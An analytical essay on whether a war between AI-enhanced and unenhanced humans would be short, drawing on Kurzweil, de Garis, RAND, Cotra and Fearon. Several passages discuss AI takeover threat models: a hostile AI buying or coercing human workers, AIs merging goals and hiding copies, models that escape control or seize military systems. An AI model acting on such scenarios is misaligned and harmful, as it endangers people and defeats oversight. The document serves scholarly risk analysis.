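In the 2005 interview with Ball, Kurzweil predicted that within twenty years a human commander would probably order a swarm of weapons to "Take that hill" and leave the tactics to the swarm. Twenty-one years later, this is only partly true. Some drones in Ukraine use AI to spot and track vehicles, or to steer themselves on the final approach, but people still pilot a great many of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes the Ukrainian motto "Let the robots fight" and describes new long-range drones that owe much of their value to human pilots, who can watch the video and change targets during the flight. Ifri (2026), a French research institute, lists the rise of autonomous warfare as one of the eight groups of technologies it examined after four years of the war.

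One obstacle is electricity. Davis estimates that a small drone carrying one of Nvidia's H100 chips and a spare battery could power the chip for roughly ten seconds. Most drones therefore leave the heavy computing to a ground station, connected by a radio link that an enemy can try to jam or a fibre-optic cable that it can cut. Better batteries and more efficient chips should ease this problem, but for now a weapon at the front can't automatically use the full capabilities of a model in a data centre.

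Armies also hesitate to give up control to machines. McCauley notes that the *PLA Daily* writers, though enthusiastic about swarms, kept people in charge of strategy, planning and handling surprises, and that other Chinese military authors do the same. He thinks this reliance on people could reduce the effect of autonomous weapons.

International law is unlikely to stop machine intelligence from being turned into armed force. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged more than 120 countries to move towards a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Deen 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the countries agreed to keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes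 the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

No army in 2026 could fight the war Kurzweil imagines, in which machines do nearly all the fighting. But armies are clearly moving in that direction, and the war de Garis predicts is still decades away.

### What the machines would need

An artilect needs chips, a building to house them and a power supply. Cotra, whose computing estimates Karnofsky used, set out in January 2026 what a population of AIs would need to survive if every human died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the AIs would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power plants. Eventually they would also need new sources of energy and raw materials. Cotra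 calls such a population "self-sufficient" and thinks today's AI systems clearly lack the necessary abilities.

People do much of this work now. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that keeping the present AI population going takes tens of millions of people. Lee points to jobs at the edges of the economy, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables or crawling under floors to connect them. A robot might do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there to do the rest.

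Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of engineers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. AI Impacts, a research group, argues from the same difficulty that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. The graphics processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and only a few companies in different parts of the world can carry out each step of making new ones.

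The superior side in Kurzweil's war includes people, so it would still have human workers, except those who belonged to the other side or lived in territory the other side held. If the camps divide every country, as de Garis expects, some of the engineers at any chip factory and some of the electricians at any power station would be Terrans, and a few hundred hostile people in the right jobs could do more harm than an infantry division.

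How much this matters depends on how long the war lasts. An army that starts with enough chips can fight for years before they wear out, so losing a chip factory would hardly affect a six-week war. But a data centre needs electricity constantly, and if its power lines fail, its generators can usually run for a few days at most before they need more fuel. An attacker who wanted to cripple an artilect quickly would therefore attack its power supply rather than its chip supply. Spreading the computing over many sites, each with its own power source, would be a sensible defence, and is close to the decentralization that Kurzweil recommended to Ball.

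A quick victory would hide the superior side's dependence on chip factories and mines. If that side failed to win quickly, it would have to hold the factories, mines and ports it needed, and people there would have time to organise against it. Its opponents would depend on the same industries for their drones, but they could still fight with simpler weapons, while an artilect could not survive without chips.

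### Hiring, persuading or replacing people

Armies and companies routinely get people to work for them without converting them to a cause. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that a hostile AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire whoever it needed. Cosmists backed by rich companies wouldn't have to steal the money. Most electricians would probably keep the power running during a war, for wages and because their own families need electricity.

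Persuasion or threats might work where wages did not. AI Impacts says an AI could try to enslave or perfectly persuade the people whose skills it lacked, but thinks this would be much harder than persuading a few chosen individuals, because the necessary people live all over the world and disagree about many things. Cotra similarly argues that a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers would be enough if machines needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, but that tens of millions are too many to recruit in secret or guard one by one.

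The number of people required should fall, since an AI could guide unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra and Lee agree that this would reduce the need for specialists, and Lee thinks such guidance will be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts a thousand workers would be enough, and hopes people would refuse to live under such an arrangement.

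Replacing people altogether requires robots, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon capable ones will arrive. Companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots when they spoke, but the robots were not very useful. Cotra suspects that they mainly lack intelligence, which better AI would supply. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too. Human hands have a remarkable sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is poor value. He also cites a company whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well and seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

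Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and possibly within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Even Lee's median, around 2076, is within the century in which de Garis expects his war. So AI's dependence on people is a strong objection to a quick machine victory in the 2030s, but a much weaker one to a quick victory in the 2080s.

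Some writers expect production to grow very fast once robots can build robots. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories could then double in number about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar rate using official US tables of what industries buy from one another. A side that doubled its factories every year while its enemy's stayed constant would multiply them about a thousandfold in ten years. Even under the square law, that would be enough to match a force ten times the side's present size.

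But a doubling time of a year is slow compared with a war of a few weeks. Annual production of 10,000 robots, doubling each year, would take a decade to reach ten million. The superior side would have to build its army before the war, when the other side could see the factories going up and might act against them.

### Nuclear retaliation

Even a side with no hope of winning can destroy its enemy's cities with nuclear weapons. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads. In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans take over a world government before the war begins, so they would presumably control many of these weapons.

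To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker has to be almost perfect. Suppose it tries to disable 1,000 warheads and has a 99.9 percent chance of success with each, independently of the others. The chance that it gets them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of getting them all, its chance of failure with each warhead must be no more than about 1 in 19,500. No military operation has come near that standard, and nobody could rehearse the whole of this attack.

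Nuclear states have also spent decades preparing for the loss of their leaders and communications. British missile submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells their commanders what to do if the government no longer exists. Hackers cannot alter these letters, which are kept in a safe on board, although a sufficiently good attacker might find the submarine.

People who expect a superior side to neutralise these weapons usually imagine it using methods that work against many of them at once, such as finding every submarine and mobile launcher with better sensors, breaking into the systems that carry orders, or shooting down whatever the enemy launched. The failures would then not be independent. A single flaw in a command system could disable hundreds of missiles, which makes complete success much more likely than the calculation suggests. But a single wrong assumption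 by the attacker about that system could also leave all the missiles working.

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) imagines that by 2030 a very capable American AI has developed defences that make any incoming weapon "inert". Zweibelson thinks such an AI would surpass nuclear weapons in military importance, and that a country without one could neither stop it nor deter its owner. Zweibelson also dismisses the idea that people could starve a hostile AI of power and resources, seeing it as a hope left over from older strategies. But the article doesn't explain how the defences would work, so the scenario only illustrates the claim.

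Zweibelson's story also ends badly for the side with the defences. China's own AI detects the American AI taking control of US military systems and attacks within twelve hours. The two AIs destroy each other and most advanced technology, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century, and neither side is sure who won. The war is short, but it is a poor example of an easy victory, because the prospect of one side becoming completely safe made the other attack.

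A real defence would raise the same problem. If the unenhanced expected to lose their nuclear deterrent soon, they would have a reason to use it first, or to sabotage the AI projects that threatened it. The attacker would need to develop its method in secret and then use it everywhere at nearly the same time. Superior intelligence would help with both, but the attacker would still be risking its own cities on an untried plan.

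A government may also choose not to retaliate if it can surrender on decent terms, but it has little reason to hold back if its people face extermination. An enhanced side that wanted to win with few losses would therefore have good reason to offer generous terms early and make them believable. In de Garis's scenario this would be difficult, because his Terrans think the survival of the species depends on the war and would have no way to check an artilect's promises.

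As far as anyone outside the governments concerned can tell, the premise that the superior side could avoid ruinous retaliation is false in the 2020s if its opponent is a major nuclear power. The premise could become true later, but better anti-tank weapons, faster planning or a hundredfold advantage in Lanchester's equations would not make it true.

### RAND's study of human extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that helped shape nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill every human being, the most extreme outcome of an attack. The study does not cover whether an AI would want to do so, or whether it could win a war by doing less.

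Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all somewhat sceptical of the danger. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to refute it by working through three cases.

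The first was nuclear war. The team concluded that even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and cold that followed, and could rebuild the species. They judged engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, but an attacker would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves once a pandemic began. A disease that killed 9,999 people in every 10,000 would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand would be enough for humanity to recover eventually. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, but deliberately releasing far more powerful greenhouse gases might.

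The team found that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, and impossible by accident in these scenarios, but could not rule it out, so the hypothesis did not quite hold. Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail unless the AI aimed to cause extinction, controlled the physical systems involved, could both persuade people to help and hide what it was doing, and could keep going after human society had collapsed. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more AI safety research, and opposes a halt to AI development.

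The Existential Risk Observatory objected that the team had tried to guess the plans of something much smarter than themselves, and that an AI need not limit itself to the three means they examined. A reader commenting on the reply answered that a critic should then be able to name another means. The objection is still reasonable, because listing the methods people have thought of can't rule out others, though the objection is not evidence that others exist.

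The Observatory's other objection, that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone, matters more for Kurzweil. In May 1940, the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 Dutch people. That figure leaves out those who died in the previous days' fighting, and the Germans had also threatened to bomb Utrecht. Even so, the war in the Netherlands lasted only five days, which supports Kurzweil if defeat means the surrender of an army and a government. The occupation lasted another five years and ended with Germany's defeat, because the Dutch had allies who kept fighting.

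The enhanced side in Kurzweil's war would have an easier task than RAND's AI. It would have human members to maintain its machines, and it would only have to win, not kill everyone. A short war is therefore possible even if the study is right to doubt extinction. But the study's nuclear case suggests that the war might not be easy, since some people would survive the use of every warhead but nobody would come through it without serious harm. The scattered communities that make extinction so difficult would also be hard to disarm, and if victory required the end of all resistance, the enhanced side would have to find them too.

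## Who would be on each side, and whether it could act together

Lanchester's equations describe two armies, and the Amish comparison involves two peoples who could easily tell each other apart. The short-war claim depends on a division about as clear as that, and on the superior side fighting as one. Kurzweil's reason for thinking the war unlikely is also the best reason to doubt that the division will exist.

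### Everyone a Cyborg

In a 2014 essay for TIME, Kurzweil complained that films about AI show one or two groups fighting for control of "the AI", or the AI fighting humanity. He wrote that AI was actually already in "1 billion or 2 billion hands". He was apparently counting smartphones, because his example was a child in Africa whose smartphone gave better access to knowledge than the American president had twenty years earlier.

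On this view, people join the enhanced side through small choices that each seem sensible at the time, without deciding to join it. Someone buys a phone, later asks an AI for help with a letter, and later still accepts an implant that most of their colleagues already have. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, finds some hope in the fact that every step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market. PC Gamer reported that he answers people who say they don't want machines in their brains with "they thought they didn't want phones either!"

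Kurzweil means the merger literally. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries in the late 2030s and connect its top layer wirelessly to artificial neurons in distant data centres. According to his book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the artificial part of a person's mind would by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and the whole mind would grow by a factor of many millions by 2045. AI would no longer compete with us because it would be part of us.

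Kurzweil has long held this view. Kurzweil (2006) said of people and their machines, "It is going to be one civilization." His remedy for hostile AI was to fill that civilization with good values, though he admitted that this was not foolproof. He also said that the civilization with the more sophisticated technology had generally prevailed in history.

The comparison with phones shows that people change their minds about useful gadgets, but it shows much less about what they think of artilects. De Garis's camps form over whether anyone should build such machines, and people often use things they disapprove of. Some people who protest against oil companies drive cars. A clerk might use AI all day because the job requires it and still vote for a party that promises to ban the next model.

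AI has also developed almost entirely outside the human brain so far. People type or talk to programs that run in somebody else's data centre, and nobody has an implant that makes them better at mathematics. Kurzweil also expects AI to come first, passing human level by 2029, with the brain link following in the late 2030s. Even if he is right about both dates, people and superhuman machines will be separate for most of a decade.

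Kurzweil would answer that it hardly matters where the added capacity is located, because technology has extended human reach since early hominids used sticks to get at higher branches. That seems fair in peacetime, but in a war an enemy could jam the connection to the cloud, and an enhanced person would lose nearly all of that capacity at once. The company that ran the data centre could have the same effect by closing that person's account. If it belonged to the other side, or wanted to stay neutral, its customers would begin the war unenhanced.

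### Where a Terran would draw the line

According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, de Garis predicts that a sizable share of humanity will refuse "being cyborged". In his scenario, these people, the Terrans, decide which camp the Cyborgs belong to and treat them as enemies.

Kurzweil's point that enhancement comes in small steps offers less protection against violence than it seems to, because people can kill each other over slight differences. In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language, went to the same churches and often married each other. Belgian administrators introduced identity cards in the 1930s that recorded each person's group, and militias at roadblocks in 1994 used those cards to decide whom to kill. The militias and their helpers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. A government hunting for people with brain implants could use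 hospital records, and anyone with a suitable receiver could detect an implant that connects to the cloud by radio.

But treating every Cyborg as an enemy would be poor strategy for the Terrans. A person with a modest implant has as much to fear as any Terran from an artilect that regards humans as pests. A sensible Terran leader would recruit such people, as Cortés recruited the Tlaxcalans, and gain engineers who understood the other side's technology. De Garis assumes that fear and revulsion will prevent this. That may be true of some Terrans, but a movement able to take over a world government would presumably know how to build a coalition.

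A purge of the kind de Garis describes is at least imaginable while Cyborgs are rare. But once most people have some machinery in their heads, Terrans would be attacking their own doctors, soldiers and children, and many Terrans would have accepted some kind of implant themselves.

### Why wide adoption weakens the short-war claim

If nearly everybody adopts the technology, as Kurzweil predicts, a war would be less likely. Any war that did break out would also be less likely to be short, because adopters would differ only in how much of the technology they had.

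The size of the remaining gap depends on how far behind the slower side is. Kurzweil calculates that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. If both sides spend the same amount of money, the faster side's advantage in computing would be:

| How far behind the slower side is | Computing the faster side gets for the same money |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 times as much |
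| 2 years | 2.8 times as much |
| 5 years | 13 times as much |
| 10 years | 180 times as much |

Computing power is a poor measure of ability and a worse one of military power, but the table gives an idea of the scale. If each doubling were worth 50 Elo points, as in the chess example, a side five years ahead would have odds of about three to one. A millionfold lead would give odds of about 300 to one, but only people who refused the technology altogether would be that far behind.

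If 1 percent of humanity refused, that would be more than 80 million people at the 2026 population, about as many as live in Germany, so "not many Terrans" could still be enough for a serious war. The short-war claim is strongest in this case, because the line between the two sides is clear and the gap between them is enormous. It is much weaker for the war de Garis predicts, in which about half of humanity opposes artilects, because that half would include many people who use AI themselves.

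Kurzweil's later writing suggests that he mostly expects conflict between groups that both have AI. In the 2014 essay he wrote that there would still be conflicts among groups of people, "each enhanced by AI". Ten years later he warned that superintelligent AI could be a decisive advantage in warfare, which would give military powers strong reasons to race for it. He asked readers whether they wouldn't want even more intelligent war machines on their own side if an enemy country sent advanced AI-controlled ones against them. The rivals in these passages are countries with similar technology. One of them might win quickly if it got far enough ahead, but its opponents, unlike the Amish, would be trying to build the same thing.

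He himself concluded that people should work towards a world in which the powers of AI are "broadly distributed". If they succeed, neither side will have the lead that a very short war requires.

### How widely AI had spread by late 2026

More than a billion people, about one in eight, now use AI. Adoption has been very fast, but slower than Kurzweil predicted in 2014, when he thought AI would enhance virtually everyone's mental capabilities within a decade. His prediction was closer if using a search engine on a phone counts as enhancement, but that kind of enhancement is unlikely to decide a war.

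Some of the strongest models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. The developer cannot recall such a model or cut off a hostile user. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranks first among open-weight models on one independent index. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best that companies offer to the public. If de Garis's Terrans existed in 2026, were willing to use AI, and could get the chips to run it, they could have nearly the same models as anyone else.

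A lead of a few months can matter a lot, though. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, and said that leaders at OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia were openly talking about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. An opponent whose best model dated from the spring would have lacked those gains.

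Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The largest gap in access to AI is therefore between the staff of a few companies and everyone else, including people who refuse to use AI and nearly all of the billion who do. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees early in the year.

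This gap has usually been temporary, because companies sell their models and rivals catch up. But some of their staff are now discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did that for years while its models improved one another, it could gain a lead that Kurzweil's argument about small purchases doesn't account for, because the public would never be able to buy those models. The company would be acting on a fear that Terrans share, that the machines are too dangerous to release.

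### Whether the machines would act together

If the superior side's strength comes mostly from its AI systems, whether it can act together depends partly on whether they can. Copies of one model start with identical weights, and therefore the same knowledge and habits. They can exchange information much faster than people can talk. A developer can retrain one copy and send the result to a million others, while an army has to train a million recruits separately. People who expect machines to act as one usually start from these facts. It seems reasonable to treat a million copies working for one owner as a single large agent.

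But two copies of a model with the same values don't always have the same aim. If the model is built to help whoever is using it and both sides have a copy, each copy will help its own side and try to defeat the other, like two soldiers who both believe in obeying their own government. Open-weight models make this quite likely, since both sides could download the same one.

Different AIs might also make peace more easily than people do. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai suggests that they could merge into one agent by combining their utility functions, the formulas that express how good each of them considers any outcome. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

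U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the first AI's goals count. If each AI gains less and less from every extra unit of resources, the merged agent will devote some resources to both sets of goals.

Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of computing power, a fight would destroy 40 of them, and the stronger AI has an 80 percent chance of taking the other 60. On average, the stronger gets 48 units from a fight and the weaker gets 12. A merged agent that spent 80 units on the first AI's goals and 20 on the second's would serve both better. People face the same arithmetic and go to war anyway, partly because neither side can be sure that the other will keep a bargain. A merged agent would have no reason to break the bargain, since it would be doing what it wanted.

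Before merging, each AI would have to verify the other's real goals and check that it had not hidden a copy of itself to keep fighting afterward. No system in 2026 can do anything like this. The idea also assumes that nobody stops them, but a company that can correct its AI or shut it down would be unlikely to let it merge with a rival's.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects AIs to stay divided. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he predicts a world much like the present one, in which many organisations supply many AIs and the best in each field have competitors of similar ability. In his account, law and competition push owners to make their AIs behave well. He compares failures to military coups or to managers stealing from a firm's owners, which harm those involved but seldom threaten the rest of the world.

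Hanson considers a violent revolution in which a coalition of AIs and their human allies seizes everyone else's property. He points out that any group with a temporary majority of force could try this now. Working adults, for example, could kill the retired and take their savings. He thinks people are deterred by fear of punishment, the difficulty of organising such a revolution, and the worry that those who join the first one could be targets in the next, more than by altruism.

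Enhancement is a matter of degree, so nearly every enhanced person in Kurzweil's war would be less enhanced than somebody else. People with a thousandfold enhancement who helped to crush the unenhanced would set a precedent that people with a millionfold enhancement could follow against them. This gives most of the enhanced side a selfish reason to protect the weakest, or at least to stay out of the war.

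The colonization of the Americas is a serious objection to Hanson's argument. The European colonial powers fought each other for centuries and still took most of the land from the people who lived there. They did not need to trust one another, and Spain's treatment of the Incas did not lead Europeans to treat Spain the same way. Everyone involved could tell colonists from natives, so robbing natives seemed to set no precedent for robbing colonists. Hanson's argument works best if there is no such clear division between the enhanced and the unenhanced. He sees the danger himself, and criticises people who fear AI for "othering" it, meaning presenting a united front against a group that seems dangerously different. He thinks the last few centuries show that people usually do better by trading with such a group.

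His optimism also rests on institutions. At a 2007 conference in San Francisco, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall repeated Hanson's remark that we already live with superhuman psychopaths, modern corporations, and we're not all dead. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reports that Hall partly credited transparency, such as the rule that outsiders audit a company's books. But Bailey added that governments are superhuman psychopaths too, and that they caused most of the 262 million violent deaths of the 20th century with fairly crude technology, so ties to an existing institution offer little reassurance if that institution is a government at war.

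The disagreement between Dai and Hanson depends a good deal on who controls the machines. As long as people do, the AIs will take up their owners' quarrels, and the enhanced side will be about as united as those owners are. If people lose control, the AIs may well cooperate better than any human alliance, but they would then form their own side. In *AI 2027*, the forecast that Kokotajlo led, the leading American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor to enforce a peace treaty that the two governments believe is for their benefit. Kurzweil's short war is between two groups of people, but in a scenario like this the enhanced group would lose along with everyone else.

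### Whether the people would act together

De Garis's scenario includes a split among the Cosmists that he doesn't discuss. The Chinese and American defence ministries adopt Cosmism because they fear each other, so if Terrans attacked one country's laboratories, the other country might welcome the attack.

Relations between the American and Chinese governments improved slightly in 2026. In September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the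 talks mentioned it. Earlier that month, six countries and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris promising to share warnings of serious incidents, but neither the United States nor China was among them.

The rivalry between the United States and China is a long way from the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century. His Terrans need such a government more than the Cosmists do. If Terrans took power only in Washington, they could close every American laboratory, but that would leave China with the lead. Many Americans who disliked artilects would oppose the closures for that reason, so the rivalry divides the Terrans as well as the Cosmists.

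Companies have a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leading AI developers who increasingly think the pace of development may soon require a slowdown, but none can slow down alone without falling behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone is better off if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others choose. Every lab might therefore prefer that they all slow down, yet still not do so itself.

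In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison 2026). Dario Amodei signed it. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers were not yet asking any company to slow down, and that they were mainly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, found the agreement striking in an industry with so many bitter rivalries.

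The signatories do not fit either of de Garis's camps. They build the machines, as Cosmists would, but share the Terrans' main fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, and told Axios that there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence. De Garis could answer that people like this will have to choose a side once war begins, and some would. Nobody can predict which side they would choose, and a laboratory that lost a third of its best researchers to the other side in the first week would lose a good part of its lead.

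People who build AI have also refused to side with their own government. In February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter calling for limits on military AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the total later reached almost a thousand, and the letter's slogan was "We Will Not Be Divided".

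A thousand signers is few compared with the nearly 200,000 people who worked for Google's parent company, and some signed anonymously. Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier, so the companies were moving in the opposite direction from what the signers wanted. Signing a letter in peacetime is also weak evidence of what someone would do during a war for survival, when most people in most countries have worked for their own side. Still, the letter suggests that a government planning to use its country's best AI in a war could not count on the cooperation of everyone who understands it.

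The superior side does not need perfect unity. If one member were strong enough to win alone and the rest stayed neutral, the war could still be short. Outside help for the other side is a much bigger problem than disunity. Foreign support greatly helped the insurgents in Lyall and Wilson's study, and an enhanced country that wanted to weaken an enhanced rival would have an obvious motive to arm that rival's Terrans. If it gave them its own AI, the gap that was supposed to make the war short would mostly disappear.

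### Doubts about the two camps

Some critics think the picture of two camps comes from religious tradition rather than evidence. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, regards de Garis's book as a religious apocalyptic scenario, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hugo de Garis*. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci compares writers such as de Garis and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian authors who divided the world into good and evil, expected it to be transformed soon, and promised new bodies to the saved. Kurzweil's prediction of minds in the cloud fits this pattern about as well as de Garis's war does.

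Geraci's comparison doesn't refute de Garis, because a prediction can resemble scripture and still come true. But it is a reason to examine closely the parts of the prediction that any apocalyptic story would include, and such stories rarely include people who are undecided. De Garis's polling leaves them out too. He asks his audiences a yes-or-no question, which would produce two camps even if everyone in the hall wanted artilects with strict limits, or wanted them in a hundred years.

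Writers at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which is sympathetic to human enhancement, have criticised the scenario for different reasons. Notaro (2014), in *Transhumanism*, makes an argument much like Kurzweil's: people already alter their minds with caffeine and antidepressants, and most may come to accept gene therapy or a wireless link to a computer as normal. Notaro calls a posthuman future inevitable and the war avoidable, and asks both sides not to start one, which is more an appeal than a forecast. Notaro also asks "primitivists and fundamentalist religious people" to embrace technological change, and anyone described that way is likely to feel that the two camps are real.

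*Transhumanism's Dark Side* (Abbott, 2012) disputes Giulio Prisco's confidence that Cosmists would never begin a war. Prisco argued that humanity is becoming gentler, and cited its growing kindness to animals as evidence. Abbott answered that the present age has the largest meat industry in history, and that people in rich countries pay others to do the slaughter out of sight. He thought the last few centuries gave everyone good reason to fear champions of progress. He also objected that Prisco ignored the harm that states and corporations do with technology, and so made people who attack scientists look merely irrational. If Abbott is right, some people on the Terran side would care little about artilects. They would be fighting the companies and governments that own the machines, and might stop if they got a share of the proceeds.

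Prisco also imagined a peaceful ending, in which the Cosmists leave for the stars and keep an embassy on Earth for any Terrans who change their minds. De Garis had also once expected the Cosmists to leave, escaping an Earth that the Terrans dominated, according to a *Wired* interview summarised in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997). Finney compared this with the views of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought machines in space would leave the Earth alone for some time, but not permanently. The two sides would then be as distinct as Kurzweil's comparison requires, with a lot of empty space between them and little to fight over at first. But the Terrans could not inspect what the Cosmists were building.

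## When the war would start

The short-war claim's remaining assumption is that the war would start after the gap between the two sides has opened. De Garis expects it to start earlier, because his Terrans know, as Kurzweil does, that they would lose if they waited. De Garis calls the time they have left to attack a "first strike" window.

Political scientists call this a preventive war, which one side starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Their theories suggest that an early war between more equal sides is a more serious danger than a late war between very unequal ones, which is unlikely.

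### Why the weaker side doesn't just give in

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting harms both sides. Whatever the result, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand without fighting. If everyone knows that the Cosmists would almost certainly win, the Terrans should concede nearly everything they would lose anyway. Wanting something badly is therefore not enough to explain a war between rational opponents. There must also be some reason why they can't agree on a deal.

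Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states go to war when they could negotiate. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may want to hide or exaggerate that strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed its claims of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it. Japan attacked and won the war the following year. Russia's belief in an easy victory had helped cause the war, and people who believe the short-war claim could make the same mistake.

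AI makes countries more likely to disagree about who would win a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI mostly can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. Two countries could therefore look at the same data centres and each expect to win.

Fearon's other reason applies even when both sides know everything. The side that is gaining strength can promise to be generous later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. Fearon stresses that the declining side need not expect an attack. It fights now because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival has grown stronger.

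In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, which is relevant because de Garis's Terrans begin with a coup. Powell uses the term "bargaining surplus" for what the two sides would save by not fighting. Peace breaks down if power shifts by more than this surplus from one period to the next, because the side gaining strength can't credibly promise enough to make up for what its opponent is about to lose.

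### A window that closes

Suppose everything the Terrans and Cosmists are fighting over is worth 1 in total. The Terrans would win a war today with probability 0.6, but once artilects exist their chance drops to 0.05. A war takes 0.2 from the Terrans and 0.1 from the Cosmists, whenever it happens.

| | Today | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terrans' chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| What fighting is worth to the Terrans | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 |
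| What fighting is worth to the Cosmists | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 |
| Terran shares that neither side would fight to change | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.15 |

A deal that permanently gave the Terrans half of everything would be better for both sides than fighting today. But after the shift the Cosmists could get 0.85 by fighting, so they would no longer accept a deal that left the Terrans more than 0.15. The Terrans can foresee this, so if the shift is about to happen, they are choosing between 0.4 from a war now and at most 0.15 from peace.

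The Cosmists might try to buy time by giving the Terrans everything until the shift. Let s be the fraction of the total value that falls in that period. The Terrans then prefer peace if

s + 0.15 × (1 − s) ≥ 0.4

which means that s must be at least 0.25 / 0.85, or about 29 percent. How long that takes depends on how much people care about the future. If they value each year 3 percent less than the year before, the first twelve years or so carry 29 percent of the total. At 1 percent, it takes about 35 years.

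Even this is generous to the Cosmists. After the shift, the Terrans would lose more by fighting than by accepting nothing, so they couldn't credibly threaten to fight for their 0.15. In Fearon's own model, the stronger side makes the demands and takes as much as it can get. The Terrans would then get nothing, and s would have to be at least 40 percent.

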